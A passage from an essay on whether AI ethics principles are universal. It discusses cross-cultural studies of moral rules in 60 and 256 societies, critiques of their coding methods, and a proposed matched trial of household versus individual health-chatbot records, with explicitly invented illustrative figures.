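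### Moral rules in 60 societies

The organisers of a collection might also find privacy in every case and conclude that it is a universal value. The best-known study to attempt something similar, *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019), tested a theory that morality is a set of solutions to problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting property.

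They used an archive of anthropologists' writings and a sample of 60 societies that other scholars had drawn up partly to reduce Galton's problem. From 603 sources they extracted 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms. Coders marked whether each paragraph presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. They made 962 such observations, and in 961 of them the behaviour was presented as good. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, some of whom admired open theft because it showed that the thief wasn't intimidated.

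This is strong evidence against the view that any behaviour people praise in one society is likely to be condemned in another. It is weaker evidence that all seven rules exist in every society. On average, the coders found 4.4 of the seven in each society, and they found more in societies that anthropologists had written more about. Many of the missing rules therefore probably existed but went unrecorded.

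Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the work to 256 societies by having software count words from a moral dictionary. They also compared the two methods on the original 60:

| Behaviour | Societies where people coding by hand found it | Societies where the software found it |
|---|---|---|
| Property | 90% | 85% |
| Family | 78% | 88% |
| Group | 73% | 95% |
| Reciprocity | 72% | 88% |
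| Deference | 58% | 92% |
| Bravery | 53% | 92% (also counts generosity) |
| Fairness | 15% | 58% |

The software probably overcounted, since it flagged 579 paragraphs for family values where hand coding had found 138. But the gap for fairness shows how much a value's apparent universality can depend on the coding. In the first study, the coders counted a paragraph as fairness only if people divided a resource to settle or prevent a dispute, and left out general praise for sharing. Their two sets of initial codes for fairness agreed little better than chance before they talked through their differences.

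Fairness is also the behaviour closest in name to an AI principle, but it has the least evidence. Coders found it in only nine societies, always with approval. If those nine were a random sample, the absence of disapproval would still be compatible with up to about 28% of societies disapproving. For property, found in 54 societies, the figure is about 5%. Fairness here also means dividing a disputed resource, which is very different from what AI guidelines mostly mean by it, such as a loan system that doesn't discriminate.

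The codebook also made positive results more likely. Coders counted a mere mention of "property rights" or "family loyalty" as approval and had no category for indifference, although the researchers say they found no clear examples of it. The coders also could not discover moral concerns outside the list of seven. The psychologist Paul Bloom, commenting on the study, pointed out that people everywhere also care about sex and the treatment of the dead. Curry and colleagues replied that cooperation might explain many of these rules too, since infidelity, for example, breaks an agreement.

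Bloom also asked what would count against the theory. The later study found more exceptions, including Bedouin who were proud of stealing an enemy's cattle and the !Kung of southern Africa, who did not value fighting. Alfano and colleagues interpret these as conflicts between cooperative values. They may be right, but if they can explain every exception this way, the theory becomes hard to refute.

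In another commentary, Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban described an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as another. The player who did more work thought it fairer to divide the money by effort, while the other thought it fairer to divide it equally. Two groups could therefore interpret an AI principle of fairness differently because of what each stands to gain, even if they share a culture.

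The philosopher David Wong noted that societies can share values and still resolve conflicts between them differently. Unlike Confucius in the story of the stolen sheep, the later Confucian Xunzi thought a son should follow what is right rather than his father when the two conflict. Curry and colleagues had the impression that societies ranked the seven values differently, but couldn't measure the differences. Wong also argued that a way of cooperating may become common for accidental reasons that don't justify it.

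A collection of AI cases would have the same difficulties. If the case schema has a compulsory field for privacy, every case will contain something about privacy. If authors write free-form accounts before they see the schema, the organisers can count how many mention privacy without being asked. The organisers could also add fields for concerns that AI principles usually omit, such as duties to ancestors, and accept "nobody here minded" as an answer. If people in unconnected places still raised privacy unprompted, that would be good evidence that the value is widely shared, but it would not show whether people ought to hold it.

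### A matched study

A better test would follow the same chatbot in several places from the beginning. Researchers could recruit 40 clinics in one country whose patients have similar incomes and phone ownership. They would use interviews to choose 20 where most patients see health information as belonging to the household and 20 where most see it as belonging to each person. Since the researchers can't assign a culture to a clinic, they would randomly assign half the clinics of each kind a chatbot that keeps separate records and the other half one that keeps a household record. Both versions would hide teenagers' questions about sex from the rest of the household, so that no family loses a basic protection because of the experiment.

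Before the launch, staff at every clinic would write down what they planned to change, why, and what they expected to happen. The researchers would publish these dated plans, because otherwise people could later describe any change as a cultural adaptation. Staff could still depart from their plans if they recorded when and why. The researchers would keep the underlying AI model the same throughout, check that their questions meant the same thing in each language, and report on every clinic that started, including those that dropped out.

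Suppose that after six months they ask users in private whether the chatbot respected their privacy, and these **invented** percentages say yes:

| Most patients' view | Separate records | Household record | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health information is the household's | 50% | 65% | +15 points |
| Health information is each person's | 60% | 50% | −10 points |

The 25-point gap between the two differences is the important figure. The household record gained in one kind of community and lost in the other, which suggests that it suited a particular view of privacy. If it had gained 15 points in both, it would simply have been the better product.

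With 50 users at each clinic, each percentage would be based on 500 people, but patients at the same clinic tend to resemble each other. Even a similarity of 0.05 in the earlier formula reduces each 500 to the equivalent of about 145 independent people. The 25-point gap would then be about three times its standard error, so chance would be unlikely to explain it. Adding clinics would help more than interviewing more people at the same ones.

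The two kinds of community might still differ in something the researchers hadn't matched, such as trust in the clinic. The researchers could check whether individuals' own views of privacy predict the same pattern within each community, and repeat the study in other countries. This would be expensive, but a company already launching a chatbot in several regions could randomise the versions for little more than the cost of the interviews.

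The researchers should also report the results separately for grandmothers, parents and teenagers. The 65% who felt that the household record respected their privacy could include nearly all the parents and very few of the daughters. Separate results would show a health ministry whom the adaptation suited, and the ministry would have to decide whether it was acceptable to suit the parents but not their daughters.
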